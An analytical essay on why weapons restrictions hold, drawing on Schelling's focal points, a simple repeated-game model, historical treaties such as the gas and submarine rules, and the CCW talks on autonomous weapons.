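# Bright lines, focal points and clear definitions in weapons restrictions

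## What counts as a bright line in weapons law

States have restricted particular weapons by treaty since the nineteenth century, and violations of some restrictions are easier to recognize than violations of others. Nuclear weapons have been used twice in war, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, as Robert Floyd noted in his *Article XIV Conference Speech* (2025), and every government would know of a third attack within hours. An attack by a drone that chose its own target is harder to recognize. The people underneath see a drone dive and explode, but they cannot tell whether a pilot picked them out through a camera or software matched them to a stored profile.

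The best-known example comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had hunted retreating fighters with drones and with munitions such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack quadcopter. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. But a person can also fly a Kargu-2 manually, according to a press account in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) therefore treats the episode as a possible use of autonomous weapons, and adds that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Such uncertainty is common, and the Turkish outlet Anews observed in November 2026 that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

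A *bright line* is a limit whose crossing all parties would recognise without further judgement. Whether an enemy has used a nuclear weapon is a question of fact, but deciding whether its air raid did excessive harm to civilians takes many facts and a judgement about what counts as excessive, on which two honest governments with the same facts may disagree.

The *first crossing* is the first event that plainly breaks a limit. It matters because the other side may respond to it. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to restrict weapons from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. They concluded that armies in wartime hold back mainly because they fear retaliation in kind, and much less because they fear legal consequences. An enemy can retaliate only for a breach it has noticed. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term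 *focal point* for an outcome that people converge on because it stands out and each expects the others to see that it does. He argued that simple limits of this kind can hold without anyone enforcing them.

A limit can therefore exist without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. They list a few cases in which rivals held back without a formal agreement, including the American and Soviet decision not to pursue neutron bombs. Settling on mutual limits through conduct rather than negotiation is called *tacit bargaining*.

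### Use bans and possession bans

A *use ban* prohibits using a weapon, while a *possession ban* prohibits having one. In practice, treaties that ban possession also ban making and stockpiling the weapon. Poison gas came under a use ban first. In the Geneva Gas Protocol of 1925, states agreed not to use it in war but remained free to keep it. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would cease to bind them if another nation broke it, a reservation that makes sense only for a state that has gas or the means to make it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession as well.

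Some restrictions take intermediate forms. States can cap the number of weapons each side holds, as the United States and Russia did with their long-range nuclear forces, or try to keep the underlying technology from spreading, as the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do.

The first violation of a use ban happens on a battlefield, usually in front of the enemy and often with victims whom doctors can examine, while that of a possession ban may happen in a warehouse that no outsider ever enters. However, a possession ban applies in peacetime, when no army is about to lose a war by obeying it. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that complicated rules survive better in peacetime for this reason. They point to the bilateral nuclear treaties of the Cold War, which were full of technical detail but needed only two parties to agree.

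### Clear words and checkable conduct

A definition is clear when the parties agree on what its words cover. *Verification* means finding out whether someone complied. Clarity and verification are separate matters, and a good deal of confusion about arms control comes from conflating them.

The ban on nuclear testing is clearly defined, but breaches cannot always be confirmed. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty covers all nuclear explosions, everywhere and by everyone. The organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of seismic, underwater, infrasound and radioactivity sensors. CTBTO (2026) says that the network can detect explosions from about 500 tonnes of TNT upward, roughly 3 per cent of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and that it detected all six tests that North Korea declared. Seismic data alone may not show that an explosion was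 nuclear. After the largest of those tests, in September 2017, more than 100 stations contributed to the analysis and the seismic signal fitted a man-made explosion, but CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* explained that analysts could confirm it was nuclear only once they had found matching airborne radioactivity.

The network cannot settle accusations about events below the threshold. In early 2026 the United States claimed that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. The dispute was over whether a test had occurred, not over what counts as one. The network had recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but CTBTO (2026) said they were far too weak for anyone to judge their cause with confidence from that data alone. On-site inspection might have helped, but it is unavailable until the treaty enters into force, and nine of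 the necessary ratifications are still missing.

A rule can also be too vague to apply even when the conduct is easy to observe. Scharre and Lamberth imagine that the states of the late nineteenth century had promised to fight without industrial technology. Observers could have watched a civilian train carry soldiers to the front, but no one could have said whether the train broke the promise. Scharre and Lamberth think a pledge of "no AI" in war would fail in the same way, because "AI" is a broad label for many techniques and the pledge would have none of the clarity of "no gas".

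Restrictions on military AI are also hard to verify. A "smart" bomb or missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one because its software is not visible from outside, and an army could change what the weapon does with an update after an inspection.

Formal inspection is not always necessary, however. Neither the 1925 gas protocol nor the 1899 declaration against expanding bullets provided for inspectors. Where soldiers can recognise a breach when it happens to them, their own observation may be enough. This is one reason clarity and verification are easily confused.

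### The general law on attacks

A weapon does not need a treaty of its own to fall under the law. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to every weapon, autonomous ones included. Three of its principles concern the way in which a party to a conflict attacks:

- *Distinction*: the parties must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at the military side.
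- *Proportionality*: an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.
- *Precautions*: an attacker must take the feasible steps that would spare civilians, such as checking the target or choosing a different time or weapon.

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside a clinic. The rule of distinction allows him to aim at the depot but not the clinic. Proportionality requires him to weigh the expected deaths in the clinic against the military value of destroying the depot. Precaution requires him to consider striking at night, when the clinic is empty, or using a smaller bomb. Only the ban on aiming at the clinic comes close to a bright line. No treaty sets how many deaths destroying a depot can justify, and which precautions are feasible depends on the means and information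 he has at the time.

The *ban on indiscriminate weapons* covers weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, either because no user could direct them at a specific military target or because no user could limit their effects as the law requires. A rifle is lawful, even though a soldier can murder civilians with it, because he can also aim it at the enemy. Another rule forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering to the soldiers they hit. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, trace both rules to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, where Article 51(4) covers indiscriminate attacks and Article 35(2) covers superfluous injury. The ICRC holds that both rules also bind states as customary law.

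States have sometimes restricted a weapon by name instead of relying only on these general rules. Glass fragments in a wound do not show up on X-rays, which makes them hard to remove and adds suffering without any military gain. A lawyer could therefore argue from the general rule that a bullet designed to leave them is unlawful. A treaty that bans undetectable fragments by name makes that argument unnecessary.

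### A person in, on or out of the loop

An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Diplomats in Geneva call these *lethal autonomous weapons systems*, or LAWS. The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on its shape or type of software. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons, because a remote operator makes every targeting decision. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, since a simple sensor and a fixed list of target characteristics can be enough.

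Military writers describe the human role with a metaphor from control engineering, in which the "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. With a human *in the loop*, a person approves each engagement. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon engages targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, no person can intervene once the weapon is running.

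A remotely piloted drone that fires only when its pilot commands it to has a human in the loop. Close-in defence guns on warships, which shoot down incoming missiles faster than a crew could aim, can operate with a human on the loop. A munition that searches for a target without a data link has no human in the loop. The Kargu-2 can move between these arrangements depending on how its user sets it.

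Human supervision blurs the categories. A gun that fires by itself while an officer watches fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the officer can switch it off, because it selects and engages targets without further intervention. In 2012, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons". Blanchard and Goussac note that this term included robots under limited supervision as well as robots with no human input. It is unclear how limited the supervision must be, since an officer with two seconds to react and one with ten minutes are both "on the loop".

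### The Geneva forum

Talks about autonomous weapons have centred on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that states adopted in October 1980 and opened for signature in April 1981. Its bans and restrictions are in protocols attached to a convention of general provisions. States accept each protocol separately, and the parties can add new ones. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counts five so far, covering undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, lasers designed to blind permanently, and unexploded ordnance left behind by wars. Campaigners' favourite precedent is the 1995 laser protocol, because states adopted it before any army had used such a weapon.

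UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties as of March 2025, of which 111 had accepted the laser protocol. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine have accepted it, but Iran and North Korea have not.

The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block the rest. They began discussing autonomous weapons at informal expert meetings in 2014 and set up a standing Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) at their 2016 review conference. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, including that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Since 2024 it has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that delegates revise from session to session. They have not settled whether it will become a treaty.

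The need for consensus limited what the CCW's review conference could agree in November 2026. Anews reported that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before, and that more than 95 countries spoke for a treaty at the review conference, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The conference nevertheless ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The group's new mandate covers 2027 and 2028, and its members are to recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take.

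Blanchard and Goussac report that most states regard arms races, accidental escalation and proliferation as outside the group's remit because the CCW deals with IHL. Those questions have gone to the General Assembly in New York, where no single state has a veto but resolutions are not binding.

### The main instruments

Eight agreements supply much of the historical evidence on bright lines. The years are those of adoption or signature.

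- **1899, Hague Declarations:** use bans on gas-filled projectiles, on expanding bullets and on explosives dropped from balloons.
- **1925, Geneva Gas Protocol:** a use ban on poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war.
- **1980, Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons:** a framework whose protocols mostly restrict or ban use.
- **1987, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty:** an American and Soviet possession ban on a class of ground-launched missiles, whatever their warhead.
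- **1993, Chemical Weapons Convention:** a use and possession ban on chemical weapons, with inspections.
- **1997, Anti-Personnel Mines Convention:** a ban on using, stockpiling, producing and transferring these mines.
- **2008, Convention on Cluster Munitions:** a similar ban on cluster munitions, with much of the detail in the definition.
- **2010, New START:** numerical limits on American and Russian strategic nuclear warheads and launchers.

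### The question

According to an old argument in the study of war, limits on weapons survive when the forbidden category is simple, visible and all-or-nothing, so "no gas" and "no nuclear weapons" can hold where "only a little gas" would not. One question is whether the limits on gas, bombing, nuclear weapons and newer delivery systems held or failed for that reason or for others, such as how useful the weapon was and how much each side feared retaliation. A second question faces the diplomats who have until 2028 to produce a text on military AI. Autonomy comes in degrees. A person may approve every shot, approve a list of targets in the morning, watch a screen ready to switch the weapon off, or launch the weapon and walk away. The question is whether any restriction can draw a line within that range clear enough that enemies could tell, in the middle of a war, when the other side had crossed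 it.

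## Schelling's argument that simple limits hold without an enforcer

The argument that simple limits last longest comes mainly from Thomas Schelling, who worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War and won the Nobel prize in economics in 2005. He set out the reasoning in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and applied it to nuclear weapons in an appendix. He developed it in *Arms and Influence* (1966) and returned to it in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). He argued that enemies nearly always share some interest in keeping a war within limits but can rarely negotiate those limits, so they settle on ones that stand out. Each side keeps to them because it fears that a limit will be gone once it is broken.

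### Why enemies bargain without talking

In a war of extermination, whatever one side loses the other gains. Schelling thought that in almost every other war, both sides do better by avoiding certain outcomes, much as a union on strike does not want to bankrupt the employer. In a later preface he recalled that even John Strachey, a former British minister who was writing a book on disarmament, had told him he had never before understood how a situation could involve both conflict and common interest.

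Agreeing on limits is still hard. Governments communicate badly in wartime, and one that offers to talk may look eager to give in. A government may also refuse to discuss limits. Soviet leaders, for example, had a reason to leave American leaders in doubt about whether a nuclear exchange could stay small, because the more confident American leaders were that it could, the readier they would be to start one.

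That leaves the two sides with tacit bargaining, like drivers in a traffic jam or neighbours who share a fence but are not on speaking terms.

### The meeting-place puzzles

Schelling gave people puzzles to test whether they could agree without talking. In the best known, two people must meet in New York on a given day, but they have not been told where or when and cannot contact each other. Most of his respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. In another, players tried to name the same side of a coin as a partner, and 36 chose heads while 6 chose tails. When he asked people to write down any positive number, two-fifths wrote 1.

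Each of these answers, such as noon, is right only if the other person also thinks of it. The players have to guess what their partners expect them to expect, and that chain of guesses has no natural end. In practice, people end it by looking for an answer so prominent that each feels sure the other has noticed it too.

An option stands out mostly by being the only one of its kind. Schelling gave some people a map with one house and many crossroads and told them to find each other. Eleven went to the house and met, while four went to crossroads, each to a different one. What stands out also depends on who is choosing. Schelling's sample came from New Haven, Connecticut, and he suspected that this explained the popularity of Grand Central as a place to meet in New York, since travellers from New Haven arrive there.

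The puzzles become more like war when the players want different things. In one, two commanders each draw a line on a map for their troops to occupy. Each wants as much land as possible, but if the lines overlap the armies fight, and if they leave a gap the position is unstable. Of 45 players, 28 drew their line exactly along a river on the map. Those who avoided the river drew 14 different lines. The commander who gets less land from the river line accepts it because he has no way to propose another.

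Extra information can obscure a focal point. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a tax of $25 without conferring, and most of them split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added facts about family size and spending habits to the question, most players chose an equal split instead. He concluded that the added detail had obscured the better signal. This result is awkward for arms control because negotiators usually improve a rule by adding detail.

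### The Korean War

Schelling saw armies doing the same thing in the Korean War (1950–1953). Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post, reprints much of the chapter in *Arms and Influence* where he listed what each side had left alone. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. Its enemies bombed nothing in South Korea, did not attack American bases in Japan, and attacked American ships at sea only from shore batteries. Within these limits both sides fought as hard as they could, with a density of fire he compared to that of the world wars.

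These limits were coarse, and most of them followed lines already on the map. A river that is also a national border is hard to mistake. Schelling thought the 38th parallel, the line of latitude that had divided the two Koreas, served just as well, even though nothing on the ground marks it, because both sides had it on their maps. According to Schelling, Chinese pilots flying bombers from Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that the raid would begin in North Korea.

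Nationality worked in a similar way. Governments treated sending soldiers as different from sending money or equipment, although an economist would say the three are interchangeable. Schelling observed that a single company of American infantry fighting beside the Israelis would look like a bigger step into a war than $5 billion in fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

### Why "none" is easier than "some"

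European armies did not use gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War. Schelling thought it unlikely that they could have reached any other understanding without talking. They might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have been fairer than a complete ban. But a complete ban has only one version, while partial limits have many, and neither side could have known which of them the other had in mind.

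The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. If ten are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven are not. If an army may use one against an airfield, it may as well use one against a bridge. Schelling thought small nuclear weapons strengthened the argument, because once engineers can build a bomb of any size and deliver it in many ways, no size stands out as the place to stop.

Schelling proposed a thought experiment in which a group of people separately write out a limit on nuclear weapons. They can include as much detail as they like, covering size, targets, warning, or who may use them, and they win a prize only if everyone writes the same thing. He predicted that people who wrote anything elaborate would match few others, if any. He said the experiment did not prove which limits would be stable in a war.

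"None" has a further advantage once a dispute is under way. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can hold there, but if he comes down to 49 the other side will expect him to keep conceding. Schelling also gave the everyday example of a child whose parent has told him not to go into the water. The child puts his feet in and says that he is not "in" the water, and by small steps the parent ends up calling to him not to swim out of sight. Each step is only slightly different from what the parent has just tolerated. A rule against getting his feet wet would have given the parent a clear limit to enforce.

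Schelling's best examples are both focal points and bright lines, but the terms mean different things. A focal point is a limit that both sides can settle on without negotiating, and a bright line is one whose breach they can recognise. A rule allowing gas only from artillery shells would have been a bright line but not a focal point, because an enemy could easily have recognised a breach, but nobody would have arrived at the rule without negotiating it.

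### What a breach costs

No court or police force enforces such a limit. Schelling argued that the sanction for breaking it is the risk of destroying it and then having to live with a worse limit or none. A breach may also weaken other limits, because it shows that nobody can take any of them for granted.

People can therefore strengthen or weaken a limit by how they act in peacetime. In 1960 Schelling suggested that a treaty against nuclear tests would reinforce the sense that nuclear weapons are different from other weapons, while digging harbours and canals with nuclear explosives would weaken it. He also warned in the lecture that an official who dislikes a limit may look for an occasion to break it when little is at stake, so that it will not be in the way later.

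A repeated game gives a rough idea of how strong this sanction has to be. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that two armies have kept a limit so far and that one of them considers breaking it:

- Keeping the limit is worth 1 in each round.
- Breaking it brings an extra 4, once.
- If the enemy recognises the breach, the limit collapses for good and is worth 0 from then on.
- The army counts a gain in the next round as worth 0.9 of the same gain today. Economists call this figure the *discount factor*.

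If the limit survives, its value from the next round onwards is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy recognises a breach. Breaking the limit then gains 4 and loses 9*p* on average, so restraint is at least as good when *p* is at least 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The limit can therefore hold even when more than half of all breaches would go unnoticed.

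Ambiguity makes a limit less valuable. Suppose that in 5 per cent of rounds one side mistakes something innocent for a breach, and restraint ends although nobody has broken the limit. The limit then survives each round with probability 0.95. If *V* is the value of a limit still in force at the start of a round, then *V* = 1 + (0.9 × 0.95)*V*, which gives *V* = 1 / 0.145, or about 6.9, compared with 10 without false alarms.

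Let *q* be the probability that restraint breaks down after a real breach. Breaking the limit raises the risk of breakdown from 0.05 to *q*, and a breakdown lowers the payoff by 0.9 × 6.9, or about 6.2. Restraint is worthwhile if 6.2 × (*q* − 0.05) is at least 4, so *q* must be at least 0.69, up from 0.44. The general formula for these payoffs is *q* ≥ 4/9 + 5*e*, where *e* is the rate of false alarms. Each additional percentage point of false alarms raises the required *q* by five points. If false alarms end restraint in more than one round in nine, even certain detection is not enough.

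An ambiguous limit makes the enemy less likely to recognise a real breach and more likely to see one that did not happen. If the enemy sees enough of these false breaches, the limit will probably collapse whatever an army does, so the army has little reason to protect it.

The model assumes a constant discount factor, but a government about to lose a war may care very little about later rounds. If the factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the future is worth only 4, and restraint is worthwhile only if detection is certain. Below 0.8, even certain detection is not enough. The model also fixes the gain from a breach at 4, while in a real war the temptation grows as the situation gets worse. It allows only one kind of breach, so no one can cheat by small steps as the child does at the water's edge.

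It is also unclear whether a limit can recover once broken. In 1960 Schelling wrote that using nuclear weapons even once would permanently discredit the limit on them. He was less sure in his 2005 lecture. If Truman had used them in Korea, he said, the horror might have renewed the inhibition, or the weapons might have come to seem useful and ordinary; "we do not know" which. If a limit can recover, a breach has less serious consequences than in the model, though a false alarm also does less harm.

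### Experiments on focal points

The arithmetic assumes that both armies have the same limit in mind. Experiments are needed to show whether they would arrive at it without talking, and Schelling called his own sample unscientific.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same questions to two groups of about 90 people each. People in one group could answer as they liked, while those in the other were rewarded for giving the same answer as an anonymous partner. Asked to name a flower, about a third of the first group and two-thirds of the second wrote "rose". Asked to name a year, 7 per cent of the first group and 61 per cent of the second wrote 1990, then the current year. People who need to match evidently look for an answer that others will look for, as Schelling had said, rather than just writing down the first thing that occurs to them.

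In these games the players had no reason to disagree. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) introduced a very small one in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. Two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they chose the same letter. When both letters paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time. When X instead paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and Y paid the reverse, the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

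When the two payoffs differed by ten cents, most players chose the letter that favoured the other person, and so failed to match. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the letter that favoured themselves, and the matching rate was still below half.

Schelling's own results had suggested that players coordinate less well when their interests conflict. In one version of heads or tails, a match on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and a match on tails paid the reverse. He reported that 16 of 22 players in one role and 15 of 22 in the other chose heads, and considered this much better than chance. But two players choosing heads at those rates would match only about 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 76 per cent in his original version, where players had no conflict of interest.

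This matters for weapons because a limit almost never suits both sides equally. A ban on gas is a greater sacrifice for the army with more gas or better masks. The laboratory players had only one attempt, whereas armies watch each other for months and can correct a misunderstanding. Not using a weapon is also a more natural choice than the letter X, particularly when neither army has used it yet. But Schelling thought that failure on the first try might ruin the chances of any limit. The experiments support his claim that people can converge without talking, but give much less support to his expectation that the side with the worse deal will go along.

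### Fear of retaliation

A simpler explanation of restraint is that each side fears the enemy will reply in kind. On this view, armies did not use gas because the other side had it too, and the simplicity of the rule made little difference. Scharre and Lamberth's survey gives this view some support, since it found that fear of retaliation was the main reason for wartime restraint.

Schelling accepted much of it. In the chapter that Isegoria reprints, he wrote that only the threat of reciprocal use could enforce the understanding on gas, and that the Geneva Protocol had merely provided an agreement both sides could keep if they chose. Governments that committed terrible crimes elsewhere often followed the Geneva rules on prisoners, which he similarly attributed to their interest in how the enemy treated their own captured soldiers.

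Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain every case in which a country held back from using nuclear weapons. According to Schelling's lecture, the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them on each other because either could have retaliated. But nuclear powers also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons, as Britain did in the Falklands and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan. Schelling attributed this second kind of restraint to the tradition of non-use.

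Retaliation also needs a trigger. Schelling pointed out that a government decides how to respond partly by asking what it will seem to have accepted if it does nothing. That question arises only when an act looks like a departure from what went before. In passages that Isegoria reprints, he describes an example he had heard of from late 1964. Syrian guns had often shelled Israeli military outposts, and the Israelis had fired back from the ground. When the guns fired on civilians, Israel sent aircraft, partly because a clear break with routine on one side seemed to call for one on the other.

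The repeated game leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that a breach brings reprisals, so that each later round is worth −1 to the army instead of 0. The army then stands to lose 18 instead of 9, and restraint is the better choice if the enemy has at least about a 22 per cent chance of recognising a breach. That is half the probability required without reprisals, but restraint still depends on the enemy being able to recognise a breach.

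Fear does not give the two sides a shared stopping point, either. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) examines a memo that Schelling wrote in July 1961, when the Soviet Union was threatening West Berlin, and that President Kennedy read. Schelling proposed that if the United States resorted to nuclear weapons, it should use a few to show resolve and raise the sense of risk, and treat the destruction of targets as incidental. The Pentagon official Paul Nitze thought this hopeless. If the Americans used three, he said, the Soviets might use six, the Americans would answer with twelve, and sooner or later someone would decide to strike first with everything. Both governments had good reason to be afraid, but Nitze could see no number between one weapon and all of them at which both would expect to stop. Schelling had made much the same point in the appendix he published the year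 before.

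## What makes a forbidden category clear, and whether clarity is enough

Schelling described clear limits mostly by example. The most powerful ones, he wrote in a passage that Scharre and Lamberth quote, are simple, "qualitative and not a matter of degree", and have boundaries that people recognise. His description contains three separate ideas, and later experience with treaties suggests two more. Together they make five tests of whether a forbidden category is clear:

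- *Simple to state.* An officer can pass on "no gas" in two words, while New START needed pages of rules on which warheads and launchers counted towards its limits.
- *All-or-nothing.* The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 closes a whole continent to military use, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five of Britain's, a ratio that a navy can exceed by a little.
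- *Visible when broken.* Soldiers can see a cloud of chlorine, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme while it was joining the 1972 convention that banned such weapons.
- *Separate from weapons that states mean to keep.* A government can give up nuclear weapons on the seabed and keep those in its submarines, but one that promises not to bomb cities still has the bombers, because it wants them for factories and railways.
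- *Resistant to redefinition.* In 1868 states banned exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, and technology later overtook that figure, although armies kept to the idea behind it.

The tests can conflict. Exceptions are the easiest way to separate a banned weapon from the ones an army wants to keep, but they make a rule harder to state. The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions deal with this by putting the exceptions in the definitions. Each treaty begins with a promise never to use the weapon under any circumstances and defines the weapon only afterwards, so the public hears a simple rule even though procurement officers have to apply a complicated one. Scharre and Lamberth think the drafters did this deliberately, because a complete prohibition does more to stigmatise a weapon.

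### Forty-four attempts at arms control

Scharre and Lamberth started from the work of two legal scholars. Sean Watts had listed six features that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, and Rebecca Crootof had listed eight factors that affect whether a ban succeeds, including whether it is narrow and clearly defines what it allows. Scharre and Lamberth then wrote case histories and reduced the factors to two groups. *Desirability* is a weapon's military value weighed against its perceived horror, and they think military value most influences whether states want a restriction. *Feasibility* has four main parts: clarity about the restraint that states want, their ability to comply, their ability to check on each other, and the number of states that have to agree.

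Clarity is therefore one of several factors, though Scharre and Lamberth call it essential. They say complete bans have usually done better than rules that forbid a weapon only in some circumstances.

The summary table in their appendix has 44 entries, each with the type of restriction and a verdict on whether it worked. Sixteen are bans on use alone. For three of these, all ancient, nobody knows whether warriors obeyed. Of the other thirteen, seven succeeded, two had mixed or partial results, and four failed or did not last. Only three entries are rules that regulate use without banning it. The submarine rules and the 1980 protocol on land mines failed, and the protocol on incendiary weapons had mixed success.

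That pattern favours complete bans, but it rests on only three partial rules. If the sixteen verdicts had fallen at random, all three would have missed a clear success about 15 per cent of the time. The result also depends on classification. The table treats the 1907 prohibition on bombing undefended cities as a ban on use, though it left armies free to bomb defended ones. If it is counted as a partial rule, the chance that all four would miss falls to about 7 per cent.

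A bigger weakness is that the table has no column for clarity. Scharre and Lamberth judged each rule's clarity in their case histories, when they already knew how the rule had turned out. Someone who had read only the treaty texts might have ranked the rules differently.

The verdicts may also be too favourable to bans whose breaches are hard to detect. The table rates the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful, with some exceptions, including the Soviet programme. A smaller programme that no defector or inspector ever exposed would not have counted against the treaty.

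### Strong rules and early failures

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, studied the rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and the use of gas. He assessed how strong each rule was before the Second World War and then looked at which ones the warring states kept.

He rated each rule on *specificity* (how precisely it defines what states should do), *durability* (how long it has existed and how well it has survived challenges), and *concordance* (how widely governments accept it). The submarine rules rated high and the bombing rules low. The gas ban was precise too, but neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the 1925 protocol.

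Stronger rules did not always produce longer restraint. The limits on submarine warfare were stronger than the limits on bombing, but they broke down first. Restraint in bombing cities lasted for some months, and the ban on gas held between the European armies throughout the war.

Legro found a better explanation in organisational culture, by which he meant each armed service's settled view of how to win a war. Services tended to keep rules that suited the war they had prepared for and to press for an end to those that did not. On this account, a rule's wording matters less than whether the navy's or air force's plans depended on breaking it.

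His result counts against the idea that precise treaty language restrains armies, since the submarine rules and the gas ban were both precise but only the gas ban held. It is weaker evidence against bright lines. Of the properties he examines, only specificity has much to do with clarity, and a rule can be specific without being all-or-nothing or setting the banned weapon apart from those that states keep. All three rules also come from a single war, in which the same governments made the decisions, so they are not three independent tests.

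### The submarine rules of 1930 and 1936

Under the old customs of naval war, a warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning but had to stop a merchant ship first. It could then search the merchant ship for forbidden cargo and seize it. It could sink the ship only in some circumstances, and only after providing for the safety of the people on board. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and the London Protocol of 1936 applied the same duties to submarines. A captain could learn in a minute that he had to give warning and make sure the crew was safe before sinking a merchant ship.

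But the rule was hard for submarines to obey. They depended on hiding, and on the surface even a lightly armed merchant ship could sink them. They also had no room for the crew of a ship they had stopped.

The rule that diplomats restated in 1930 and 1936 had already collapsed once, during the First World War. German submarines at first followed it, firing warning shots, searching merchant ships and seeing to the crews' safety. But Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913 and, Scharre and Lamberth recount, told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. It also told them to ram submarines on the surface. In February 1915, in response to the British blockade, Germany declared a zone around the British Isles in which it would sink merchant ships without warning. After a submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* that May, killing more than 1,000 people, American protests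 led Germany to restore some restraint, which it abandoned in January 1917.

The limits on submarine warfare collapsed faster in the Second World War than in the First. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even an unarmed ship could now radio a submarine's position to the Royal Navy. Within weeks Germany allowed its captains to attack without warning any ship they were certain was hostile, any ship sailing without lights near the British Isles, and any ship that used its radio when stopped. Scharre and Lamberth think it would be unfair to describe this as allowing attacks on civilians, because ships that behaved in these ways had in effect joined the fighting. The United States, which had protested against submarine warfare in 1915, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare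 against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

The rule was simple to state, and breaches were often visible, since survivors could say whether they had received a warning. It did badly on the other tests:

- It looked all-or-nothing, but the term "merchant ship" was not. A freighter with one gun on deck, a radio and orders to ram was part civilian and part combatant, and the rule gave a submarine captain no agreed point at which its protection ended.
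- It did not separate the forbidden act from a weapon that navies meant to keep. The same submarine could lawfully torpedo a cruiser in the morning and unlawfully torpedo a freighter in the afternoon.
- It did not survive new technology. Its authors had taken it from the age of surface warships, and radio then turned the ships it protected into lookouts.

A complete ban on submarines would have passed more of these tests. Britain proposed one at the Washington conference of 1921–1922, but France and other countries replied that the problem was how navies used submarines, not the weapon itself. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have worked better, and they see no other limit on submarines that would have stood out as "no gas" did.

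Factors other than clarity could also explain why gas was banned and submarines were not. According to an abstract for a talk at Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs, people condemned both weapons as barbaric during the First World War, but only the attempts to ban gas succeeded afterwards. The speaker attributed the difference to rhetoric, institutions, and how armies and navies had used the weapons. Legro's explanation, based on the habits of armed services, also fits, because submarine crews had trained to raid shipping, while few generals had planned around gas.

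### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Some restrictions have lasted without a clear line. From the early seventeenth century, Japan's rulers largely gave up firearms for about 250 years without ever formally outlawing them. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one city, put them on salaries and ordered very few guns. It could do this because it controlled the whole country and faced no armed rival that it had to trust. The complicated nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which needed only two parties and applied in peacetime, are another example. A limit can be less simple when one government can enforce it at home, or when two governments have time to argue over the details.

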